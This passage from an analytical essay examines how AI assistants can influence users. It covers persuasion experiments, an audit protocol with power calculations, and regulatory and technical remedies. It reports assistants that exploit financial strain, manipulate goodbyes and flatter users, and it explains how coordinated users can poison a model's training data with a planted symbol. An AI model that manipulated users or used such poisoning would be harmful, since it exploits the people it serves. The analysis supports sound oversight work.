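In the customer-service study, Jiang and colleagues showed that assistants adapt their arguments to a customer's situation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested whether personalization makes arguments work better by giving some of the models information about the participant. In the simplest version, this was the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others, the researchers added nine facts such as age, gender and party, and trained models to use them. Personalization increased the effect by 0.43 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point.

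In the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* is somewhat more favorable to tailoring. In one of its experiments, people found AI-written political messages more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and they were willing to give more money to the politician who used them. An increase of one standard deviation in how liberal a person was was associated with an extra $2 out of $100 for a politician who used liberal rather than conservative messages.

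Personalization can help only if people respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that earlier research has disputed that they do. Suppose one argument moves half of the population by 10 points and the other half by 8, and a second argument does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument moves opinions by 9 points on average, and sending each person the argument that works better on them moves opinions by 10. Personalization adds only 1 point, even though the sender knows which half each person is in.

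A dominant AI system could therefore get most of its persuasive effect by giving everyone similar arguments. It is unclear from the evidence how persuasive an assistant could be if it knew a user's worries, habits and past decisions from a year of conversations.

### Effects that fade and effects that may build up

One month after the first experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. According to PsyPost, Lin and colleagues contacted their participants again weeks later and found that about a third of the initial shift remained.

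In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) resurveyed 2,782 participants from their comparison of AI and human persuaders after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

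If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 1% would be left after five months. But 14% remained in the follow-up, which suggests that opinions drift back quickly at first and more slowly later, although the two studies used different models and issues.

People who use an assistant every day might be persuaded again before the last effect has faded. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the effect would level off at about 17 points. But later conversations may add less, because the assistant has already used its best arguments or because less disagreement remains. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question.

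Several studies from 2026 followed people through repeated use of an AI, mostly to measure how they felt about it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a user profile from a survey, and the third's received no information about the user.

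Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, but these changes were about the same in all three groups. In a task at the end, personalization did not make people accept impossible suggestions more often. People whose chatbot had a memory did accept plausible suggestions slightly more often, but the researchers treat this result as exploratory. After the first conversation, the two groups with personalized chatbots were 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to follow the advice than the third group. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, so its instructions to personalize may have been enough to put people off.

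Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes that all three groups shared to repeated exposure. But the trial had no comparison group that didn't talk with a chatbot, and people may rate something differently the fifth time they answer the same questions, even without talking to one.

In the longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. The title gives the main result. The experiment comes closer to measuring common-policy influence because the chatbots differed in their general manner toward everyone. The comparison between the flattering and neutral chatbots is the most informative for this purpose, because the group without a chatbot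 had no task between the first and last surveys and so wasn't prompted to think about a personal problem four times a week.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing feelings with an AI once made people more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. In a later month-long study with OpenAI, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI daily about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The effect of the assigned topic can show how habits form, but the study did not vary how the system treated people. A company would need to vary its own policy to measure that policy's influence.

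Longer use does not always produce measurable dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up a 2024 trial in which people used AI for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. These participants reported more attachment to the AI and more satisfaction with it, but neither they nor the comparison group reported a measurable increase in dependency. The follow-up a year later looked for characteristics and motives that predict problematic use. These predictors can help identify vulnerable people, but they don't show that the AI caused the problem.

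### From paid participants to a whole population

Performative power is an average over all users, including those who never discuss politics with an assistant. If 5% of users have a conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, an initial effect of 12.9 points averages 0.65 points across all users, and the 1.9 points left months later average about 0.1. This calculation assumes that people who seek out such conversations react like people paid to have them.

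Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that many people would choose to have long, detailed political discussions with an AI. Their participants could stop after two exchanges without losing any pay, but conversations lasted seven on average. However, the participants had signed up for a paid study, so this doesn't show that they would start such a conversation at home. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the voters in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

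Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that voters encounter many opposing messages and can avoid sources they dislike. If two campaigns use equally persuasive systems on the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out. This canceling protects voters less if both campaigns depend on the same company, because that company can decide which positions its model argues for.

Distrust can also limit influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three replies to correct a misconception about economics, and it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. According to the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, merely labeling a message as AI-written has not been found to make it less persuasive.

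These objections are strongest against predictions that AI will decide elections. They are weaker when people ask an assistant for advice, because users start those conversations and may not look for a second opinion. An assistant can recommend a supplier or a medical clinic without holding the user's attention for 14 minutes, the typical length of the 2026 policy debates. The search experiment found large effects on everyday choices that took seconds.

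Records of real conversations avoid the problem of paid participants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for those that could lead users to form a distorted view of reality, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common when people asked about relationships or lifestyle. Some users had Claude write entire personal messages and seemed to send them word for word. The share of conversations that could have these effects rose over time, and users rated such conversations higher than others.

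At one in a thousand, a service with millions of conversations a day would still have thousands of such conversations daily. The share of users who ever have one could be higher than the rate per conversation. The study also measured potential for harm, not influence. A user who sends a message that Claude wrote might have sent something similar anyway, and what would have happened with a different assistant can't be determined from conversation records alone. The high ratings are a reason for concern about training on feedback, which is how models in the experiments of Williams and colleagues learned to target users.

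### A protocol for separating the three routes

Suppose most households in a country use the same AI assistant for shopping, and about half of them buy from the company's partner store in a given month. The company, or an auditor with access to its system, wants to know how much it could change this share. It can assign users at random to five groups:

| Group | Delivery from the partner store | What the assistant writes | Who gets priority service from the assistant |
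|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Paid | Neutral comparison of stores | Nobody |
| 2. Better terms | Free | Neutral comparison, including the free delivery | Nobody |
| 3. Recommendation | Paid | Recommends the partner store | Nobody |
| 4. Reward for buying | Paid | Neutral comparison | Users who bought from the partner store the week before |
| 5. Same reward without the condition | Paid | Neutral comparison | Each user gets it in the same weeks as a randomly chosen user in group 4 |

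The difference between groups 2 and 1 estimates common-policy influence, because free delivery changes what is in each group member's interest. The difference between groups 3 and 1 estimates informational influence, because only the message changes. If users would take a recommendation as a hint of better terms, the assistant has to state the terms clearly in groups 1 and 3.

Conditional influence is the difference between groups 4 and 5. Both groups get the same amount of priority service, but only users in group 4 can earn it by buying from the partner store. Comparing group 4 with the baseline would not isolate the effect of the condition, because priority service might lead people to use the assistant more, and therefore to shop more, even without conditions.

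The assistant should explain the rule to both groups at the start, because users can only respond to a reward they know about. Researchers could measure how many users discover the rule themselves by adding another group that receives the same reward as group 4 without an explanation.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

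where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who buy from the partner store in the two groups. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if there is one. To detect a shift from 50% to 52%, each group needs about 9,800 users.

With three comparisons, a simple correction for multiple testing raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the number of users needed per group to about 13,000. The five groups then need 65,000 users in total, or about 81,000 if one in five drops out. The larger total is slightly more than the number of participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, and a tiny share of a dominant assistant's users.

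Smaller effects quickly become expensive to measure:

| What the study should detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| A shift of 2 percentage points | 9,800 |
| A shift of 2 points among the half of users who notice the policy, and none among the rest | 39,000 |
| What remains of a 2-point shift after two thirds of it has faded | 88,000 |

Studies that measure opinions on a 100-point scale can need fewer people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 2-point shift takes about 2,450 people per group. If the researchers also know each person's initial rating, and it correlates at 0.8 with the later one, about 880 per group are enough.

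By these standards, most studies of repeated use are small. Akbulut and colleagues planned theirs to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points for a yes-or-no choice near 50%. An average of 331 people per group finished, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points in such a choice. They found no difference between their groups, but they could have missed smaller effects that would matter in a population of millions.

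In this form, the protocol tests rewards that depend on one user's conduct, so its result should not change with N. If the company gave the same response to a whole group, conditional influence should weaken as the group grew. One could test this by comparing groups of ten with groups of 1,000, each with and without a condition. Users in the same group all receive the same response, so they provide less information than the same number of separate users. If choices within a group have a correlation of 0.01, detecting a 2-point difference between the effects in small and large groups takes about 119,000 users in each of the four arms.

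Users may also influence one another, for example when a family shares an account or when sellers raise prices because demand has gone up. Assigning everyone in a household or town to the same group reduces the problem but again requires more people. A policy that the company tries on 1% of users may also have a different effect when everyone knows about it, especially for a service whose value depends on how many others use it.

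If a comparison with 9,800 users per group shows no difference, the 95% confidence interval still extends about 1.4 points in each direction. The tested policy is then unlikely to have a larger average effect, but performative power also covers policies that nobody has tried.

Researchers have tested informational influence many times, mostly by measuring how a single conversation affects an opinion. They have also tested a few common policies, such as the order of search results and a chatbot's tendency to flatter, and have followed the effects of flattery for three weeks. None of these experiments compared users whose later treatment by an assistant depended on their behavior with users who received the same amount of good treatment regardless of what they did. The memory condition in *Tailored to you* comes closest, but that chatbot used past conversations to adapt its advice and could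 not give or withhold rewards.

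## Choosing measures that reduce the influence

A measure that stops the shopping assistant's company from rewarding people who buy from its partner store may not stop it from recommending the store or making delivery free for everyone. Free delivery makes users better off, so it may not need to be stopped. The choice of measure therefore depends on which form of influence causes the harm.

### Limits on memory and personalization

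To influence a large population through threats or rewards, a company has to treat people separately, or at least in small groups. A regulator could therefore set a minimum size for the groups of users that the company must treat alike. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a single response to the latest record can give at most 144 people a reason to comply. If each group has 1,000 members, at most about 14% of users can have such a reason. With groups of 100,000, the limit is about 0.14%.

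In the running example, limiting how long the company may keep records reduces its influence only slightly, because the threat of one harsh period works on nearly the same people as the threat of a permanent ban. A company that must delete its records after a month can still punish a refusal the following week. To remove the threat, the company would have to delete its record of what a user did before the assistant next decides how to treat that user.

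These limits do not affect common policies, and they weaken persuasion only slightly, since personalization added 0.43 points to the average opinion shift in the UK experiments. The airline's assistant did not need memory of earlier conversations, because the customer mentioned being short of money during the current conversation. However, uniform treatment protects small groups who react unusually, such as the gameable 2% of the therapy chatbot's users.

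Personalization also serves users, who may not want to explain an allergy or a medical history in every conversation. The strongest objection to a common policy is that it concentrates errors. Suppose that every version of an assistant has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. If a million people use the same version, there is a 1% chance that a fault harms all of them. If they use a hundred independent versions with 10,000 people each, the expected number of people harmed is the same, but a fault in one version harms only 10,000. But a fault that affects everyone is easier to notice. Users spotted Grok's strange replies within hours.

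### Noise in each user's data

A regulator could also let the company keep separate records but make them too noisy to act on. Suppose each user's device reports whether the user bought from the partner store, but randomly reverses a large share of the reports. By the theorem of Pai and colleagues, the most anyone can gain by ignoring the future is (δ/(1 − δ))(ε + γ) times the payoff range. No threat or reward can make up for a larger sacrifice. Here γ is zero, and ε depends on the share of reports the device reverses. The table applies the bound to the running example with δ = 0.9, where the payoff range is 11 points and a user who complies gives up 1 point.

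| ε | Reports reversed | Largest sacrifice a threat can motivate | Typical error in the estimated share of buyers, one million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.9 of the range, or 9.9 points | 1 percentage point |
| 0.01 | 49.75% | 0.09 of the range, or 0.99 points | 10 percentage points |
| 0.001 | 49.975% | 0.009 of the range, or 0.1 points | 100 percentage points |

An ε of 0.1 rules out hardly any threats, while an ε of 0.01 is just small enough to make all of them too weak. More noise is needed when users are more patient. At δ = 0.99, ε must be below about 0.0009.

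The last column shows the loss of accuracy. With an ε of 0.01, the company can barely tell whether 40% or 50% of a million users buy from the store, which it may need to know for harmless reasons such as planning deliveries. An independent body could reduce this loss by collecting the true reports and giving the company only a noisy total. For the same ε, random noise of about 140 people is enough, which leaves the total accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

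Adding noise to data does not reduce the influence of messages that need no data. The adviser who sells to 60% of users knows nothing about any of them, so its ε is already zero. An offer of free delivery to everyone also has an ε of zero.

An assistant also has to read a user's messages to answer them, so noise in the conversation would ruin the service. A regulator can require noise in stored records and training data, but the assistant can still respond to what the user has just said. Noise also hides a single decision better than a habit. With an ε of 0.1, about 400 reports are enough to distinguish with moderate confidence between someone who always buys from the partner store and someone who never does, and the company can use that knowledge to choose its messages.

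### Portability and rival systems

Rival services reduce how much a user loses if the dominant player carries out a threat. In the running example with a discount factor of 0.9, the threat fails only if a rival can replace more than 8.6 of the 10 points that a user loses in a harsh period. A rival that replaces half of the loss therefore does not change what this user does, and portability has to be nearly complete before it helps.

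Rivals also improve the terms users get under a common policy. When the large player committed to being generous 34% of the time, users gained only 0.02 points per period by complying. If a rival offers users a net gain of 1 point, the large player has to be generous two thirds of the time to keep them. Users still comply and gain more by doing so, while the large player's payoff falls from 9.32 to 8.67 points.

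China now requires part of this for AI companions. Providers must let users copy and delete their chat histories, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). But a chat history may not be enough to reproduce the service. AP's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* describes people who tried to revive lost companions by uploading old chats to other apps. A 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years found that the alternative her provider suggested was not the same.

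Portability reduces privacy, because a second company gets the same intimate record and could use it for threats of its own. It also does little to limit persuasion if the rivals build on the same model. Competition might make persuasion worse. In the Claude conversations that *Who's in Charge?* examined, users gave higher ratings to exchanges that could distort their judgment, so a company that stops flattering its users may lose some of them to a rival that continues.

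### Pooled records

Pooling conversations from many users might reveal a hidden policy that a single user, seeing only their own conversations, can't tell from an accident. Suppose an assistant misleads 1% of its users, and auditors check one randomly chosen conversation from each of n users. The chance of missing every case is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 conversations give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the assistant misleads 0.1% of users, auditors need about 3,000 conversations, and at 0.01% they need about 30,000.

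These numbers hold only if the auditors recognize every misleading conversation. If they miss half of them, they need about 600 conversations to detect a rate of 1%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If auditors wrongly flag 1% of honest conversations, a sample of 300 will contain about three flagged cases even when the assistant misleads nobody. To tell a flag rate of 2% from one of 1%, they would need about 2,300 conversations from the assistant and another 2,300 from an assistant they know to be honest.

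Volunteers are also not a random sample. If misled users are a third as likely as others to donate their conversations, perhaps because they are embarrassed or trust the assistant completely, the required number rises from 300 to about 900. Auditors can avoid this problem by sending the assistant their own pairs of messages that differ in one detail, such as whether the customer is short of money. Jiang and colleagues used such pairs to show that assistants exploit financial strain. Paired messages don't work if the assistant reacts to a long history that the auditors' accounts lack.

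Pooling conversations reduces users' privacy, and the law can restrict it. China's rules, for example, forbid companion providers from sharing users' conversations with third parties without the user's explicit consent or another legal basis, so a pool there would mostly depend on users donating their conversations.

Pooled records stop the adviser from misleading users about its rule, but they don't make it choose a rule that helps them. If everybody can check the totals, the adviser can credibly recommend one bad product for every good one, and users then gain nothing from its advice.

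Publicity can also strengthen threats, because a threat deters only people who know about it. Suppose the pool reveals that users who refuse an offer get worse service afterwards. Unless users can leave or a regulator steps in, some who hadn't noticed the pattern now have a reason to accept the offer.

### Users who act together

One user among millions has almost no effect on a system that learns from all of them, but a coordinated group can act as one larger player. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) tested how large such a group has to be. They trained a language model to tag resumes with skills, using almost 30,000 resumes from a platform for freelancers. The group inserted an unusual symbol into its resumes and changed their skill labels in the training data, so that the model would associate the symbol with a skill the group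 chose.

This worked almost perfectly with fewer than a hundred altered resumes, or about a third of 1%. When members could change only the text, not the labels, they needed a few hundred, or around 1%. These results come from more than 2,000 training runs. The symbol's position in the resume made little difference, as long as nobody else used that symbol. Better-trained models were easier to steer.

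A few hundred people out of 30,000 barely change an average. They succeed because hardly anyone else uses the symbol, so they supply most of what the model learns about it. If a share α of users join the group, and the symbol appears in a share ξ of everyone else's data, the theory of Hardt and colleagues limits the group's failure rate against an optimal classifier to

ξ(1 − α)/α.

A group of 0.1% of users fails at most 10% of the time if it uses a symbol found in one of 10,000 ordinary resumes, but the same guarantee requires half of all users if the symbol is found in 10% of resumes.

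Deterring the large player by simply refusing to cooperate takes many more people. In the running example, suppose a group refuses forever once the large player has been harsh, while everyone else complies regardless. The large player saves 2 points per period by being harsh and loses 10 points multiplied by the group's share of the small players. At a discount factor of 0.9, the group must make up at least 22% of the small players to deter it.

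Later work has extended the idea to recommendations. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with an industry-scale playlist model in which adding one song to randomly chosen playlists in the training data increased recommendations of that song and hardly worsened service for other users. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions similar research on raising prices on ride-hailing platforms, where drivers would gain at the expense of passengers.

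Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group acted on the same system. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on success that a group can compute with only partial knowledge of the others.

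Privacy noise makes collective action harder too. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) studies a training method that limits how far any one person's data can push the model and then adds random noise. It finds, in theory and in simulations on several datasets, that this reduces a group's influence, although a group can still succeed under strict privacy. The definition of differential privacy also limits groups. With an ε of 0.01, one person can change the odds of any outcome by up to about 1%, and a hundred people together can change them by a factor of up to about 2.7. A regulator who demands a lot of noise to protect individuals from threats therefore also weakens their ability to organize.

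The most serious objection is that the method works equally well for spammers. A company can't easily distinguish freelancers who want fairer treatment from a firm that plants a signal to promote its product, and a filter against one will often stop the other. The group also needs its members to keep taking part. Each member makes little difference to whether the group succeeds, so if taking part is any burden, members are tempted to leave it to others, like Hume's thousand neighbours. Adding a hidden symbol to a resume is almost no burden.

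None of these experiments involved a general AI assistant, so we can only infer that such a group might be able to change how an assistant treats a particular phrase or product. Any change would have to wait until the company next trained the model on users' data.

### What the law prohibits

According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system aims to materially distort behavior or has that effect, and significant harm is reasonably likely. The European Commission published guidelines on these prohibitions on 4 February 2025, after the bans took effect. MLex's *AI Act's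 guidelines on prohibitions published by EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding.

These prohibitions mainly concern informational influence. An openly announced reward for shopping at the partner store deceives nobody, so the article probably doesn't cover it, and it is even less likely to cover free delivery for everyone. The airline's assistant is a closer match because it exploited a customer's lack of money, but the $270 the customer stood to lose may not count as significant harm. A dominant system can take a little from each of many people, and assessing the harm to one person at a time would miss this.

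Because an effect is enough, authorities don't have to prove what the company intended. But they do need to know what users would have done otherwise, and usually only the company can run the experiment that would show this. The article also has gaps when the large player is a government, because the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to the prohibited practices (DLA Piper, 2025).

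China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are narrower in scope but more specific about conduct. Latham & Watkins explain that the rules cover services that provide ongoing emotional interaction and exclude customer service, work assistants and education. The airline's assistant would so fall outside them. Companion providers may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them, or cater to users so excessively that they become dependent. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This last rule targets the conduct that De Freitas and colleagues found in 37% of companions' replies to a goodbye.

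The rules also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use if a user shows signs of dependence. This seems to fit the evidence less well, because the most effective goodbye message kept people for a minute and a half. An app could manipulate every goodbye without keeping anyone long enough to trigger the reminder.

Fines go up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or 3 cents per user for a service with a million users. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, a much more serious threat. They deal with few enough companies to watch each one, so they don't have the problem of noticing one small player among millions.

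Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that, in response to the new rules, three of China's largest AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, suspended the features that let users create AI characters. The suspensions removed both the manipulation and the companionship some users valued. More than a month later, Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* described a student who now sees how long she has chatted each day, and reported that some minors had found ways around the age checks. Neither report measures whether users have become less dependent.

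### What developers promise

Developers have also begun to address manipulation in their safety policies. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes situations, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. Google may then release the model only after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

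The threshold covers people's misuse of a model, but not goals that the developer gives the model or flattery that emerges from training on users' ratings, though the framework says that Google's other safety practices deal with less severe risks. The framework also treats background checks and access restrictions as sufficient against misuse by insiders, but the unauthorized change to Grok's instructions suggests that such controls should be tested.

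Google's research measures more than its threshold covers. In a post from March, Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that measure both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. The second measure could reveal harm that nobody intended. But the company decides for itself when a model has reached the threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Outside auditors with pooled records or test accounts could provide some of that accountability.

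For each measure, the table lists the route it mainly affects and a result that would show the measure works. In the shopping experiment, Group 4's priority service depended on where its members shopped, while Group 5's did not.

| Measure | Route affected | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on memory and personalization | Conditional | The difference between groups 4 and 5 shrinks when the assistant must treat large groups alike |
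| Noise in users' data | Conditional | The same difference disappears, while totals remain accurate enough to use |
| Portability and rivals | Conditional, and the terms of common policies | Users who can take their history elsewhere stop giving in to threats, and the company offers better terms |
| Pooled records | Informational | Auditors find a misleading policy that someone planted as a test |
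| Coordinated users | Common-policy | A model trained with the group's data treats people differently from one trained without it |
| Bans on manipulation | Informational | Random tests find fewer manipulative replies than before, and users make fewer choices they would reject if fully informed |
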